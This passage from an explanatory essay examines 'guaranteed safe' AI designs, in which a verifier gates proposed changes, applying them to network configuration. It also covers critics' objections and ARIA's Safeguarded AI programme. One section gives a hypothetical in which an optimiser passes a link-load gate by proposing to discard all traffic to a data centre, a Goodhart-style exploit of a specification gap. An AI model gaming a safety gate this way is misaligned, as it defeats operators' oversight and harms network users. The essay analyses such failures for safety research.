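The state of the network can shift after a change is checked but before it takes effect, as in the AWS outage. EvidenceNet reduces this risk by running its gate again immediately before it submits the work as complete. Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose approvals that expire, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. An expiry time could have stopped AWS's slow Enactor from writing plan 110, but only if the Enactor checked the expiry time as part of the write.

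Omissions in the specification get more dangerous as proposers get better at optimising. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks safety in normal conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In the four-site company, for example, the gate enforces only the 80% limit on link load, and the optimiser tries to reduce the load on the busiest link. If the optimiser proposed that West's router discard everything addressed to the data centre, the busiest link would be only 35% full, compared with 65% under proposal B, and the change would pass the gate. A reachability invariant would block the change, but only if the operator had thought to include one.

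The paper suggests that AI could help here too, by proposing specifications or finding cases that two candidate specifications treat differently. Clarify already does something similar when it prompts an operator about a route whose handling depends on which of two positions a rule takes. It can do this because a rule has a finite number of possible positions, whereas nobody can list every property that a network's users depend on.

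### Can a proof say anything about the real world?

Critics of the design accept that formal proofs work for mathematics and software, but object that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model it uses. The threats that worry AI safety researchers most, such as engineered viruses or mass manipulation, involve human bodies and minds that nobody can model precisely. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Critics also doubt that AI will remove these obstacles before dangerous AI systems arrive.

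*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares one such biological proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The talk supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda but acknowledges that such world models remain difficult to build.

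Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the argument that the world is too complex:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, then so are sufficiently accurate world models.
- Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

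Some proponents add that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are feasible, instead of verifying existing ones. AI would supply a proof with each design, and a small trusted program would check it.

The network cases support the critics' view that a proof can cover only some failures, since most of ByteDance's incidents had causes other than network changes. The defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage was in server software and caused failures under load, which a model of routes and filters doesn't represent. A proof also depends on accurate starting conditions. The retailer's records contained more than 200,000 duplicate addresses, so a model built directly from them would contain errors.

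But the objection is much weaker for networks than for biology, because much of what a network verifier models is itself software. AWS's empty endpoint and Google's simultaneous shutdowns broke rules about records and jobs that a program could have enforced without modeling the physical world. These rules come close to Level 5 on the world-model scale. The limit on how far an xApp can move a setting in one step is similar, because it holds under any radio conditions.

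The first reply is mathematically sound, but the offset example shows that accurately stated uncertainty can cause a gate to reject almost every change. The second reply is less convincing for closed loops than for an agent that plans a long sequence of steps in advance. An xApp can keep a cell running well without an accurate long-range model because it measures the result and corrects itself four times a second.

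The third reply is right about assumptions. The gate at the four-site company uses a stated capacity for each link, which an engineer can check against the equipment, whereas the optimiser's outdated capacity was hidden in its training data. But some safeguards need fewer assumptions. A staged rollout works without anyone predicting how a new software version will fail, as long as the failure shows up on the first few devices. An operator who can't build a good enough model can still limit the damage from a failure, but can't say how likely the failure is.

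The verifier can also be wrong, as Facebook's audit tool was. The guaranteed-safe design addresses this by keeping the trusted program small, but network verifiers are large programs, and their results don't come with proofs that a smaller program could check. Protogeros and colleagues note that even prominent verifiers contain modelling errors. Their experiment with coding agents gives the design's proponents some support on cost but not on correctness.

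### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into trying to build the design. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. The original plan covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the call for applications invited proposals to use a "gatekeeper AI" in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunication networks.

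At least one telecom project appears to have followed. Longterm Wiki, a third-party site that collects grant records, lists "Safeguarded AI for Energy Savings in Radio Access Networks", by the grantee Net AI, as active in April 2026. It also reports that the first-phase application projects would run to their planned end. Energy saving is hard for the design because a gate that decides whether a cell may switch off has to predict whether neighbouring cells can cover the gap.

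ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part, but it cancelled this in late 2025 and put the money into the mathematical tools instead. In an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership said it would probably not have selected any team, and that it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities anyway.

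Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives another reason for the change in its thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Safeguarded AI now aims to use AI to reduce the labour of writing the proofs that formal verification requires.

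ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) opened its cybersecurity work with a call for proposals dated 20 May. ARIA now accepts applications on a rolling basis from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. This work could eventually help network operators, because network verifiers assume that routers' own software works correctly.

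The programme still lists telecommunications, but only as a field it might enter once the tools mature. Ammann's examples include optimising telecom networks, managing power grids and routing transport. In May 2026 the tools were fully funded, and some money for applications was still unallocated. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call for applications that year.
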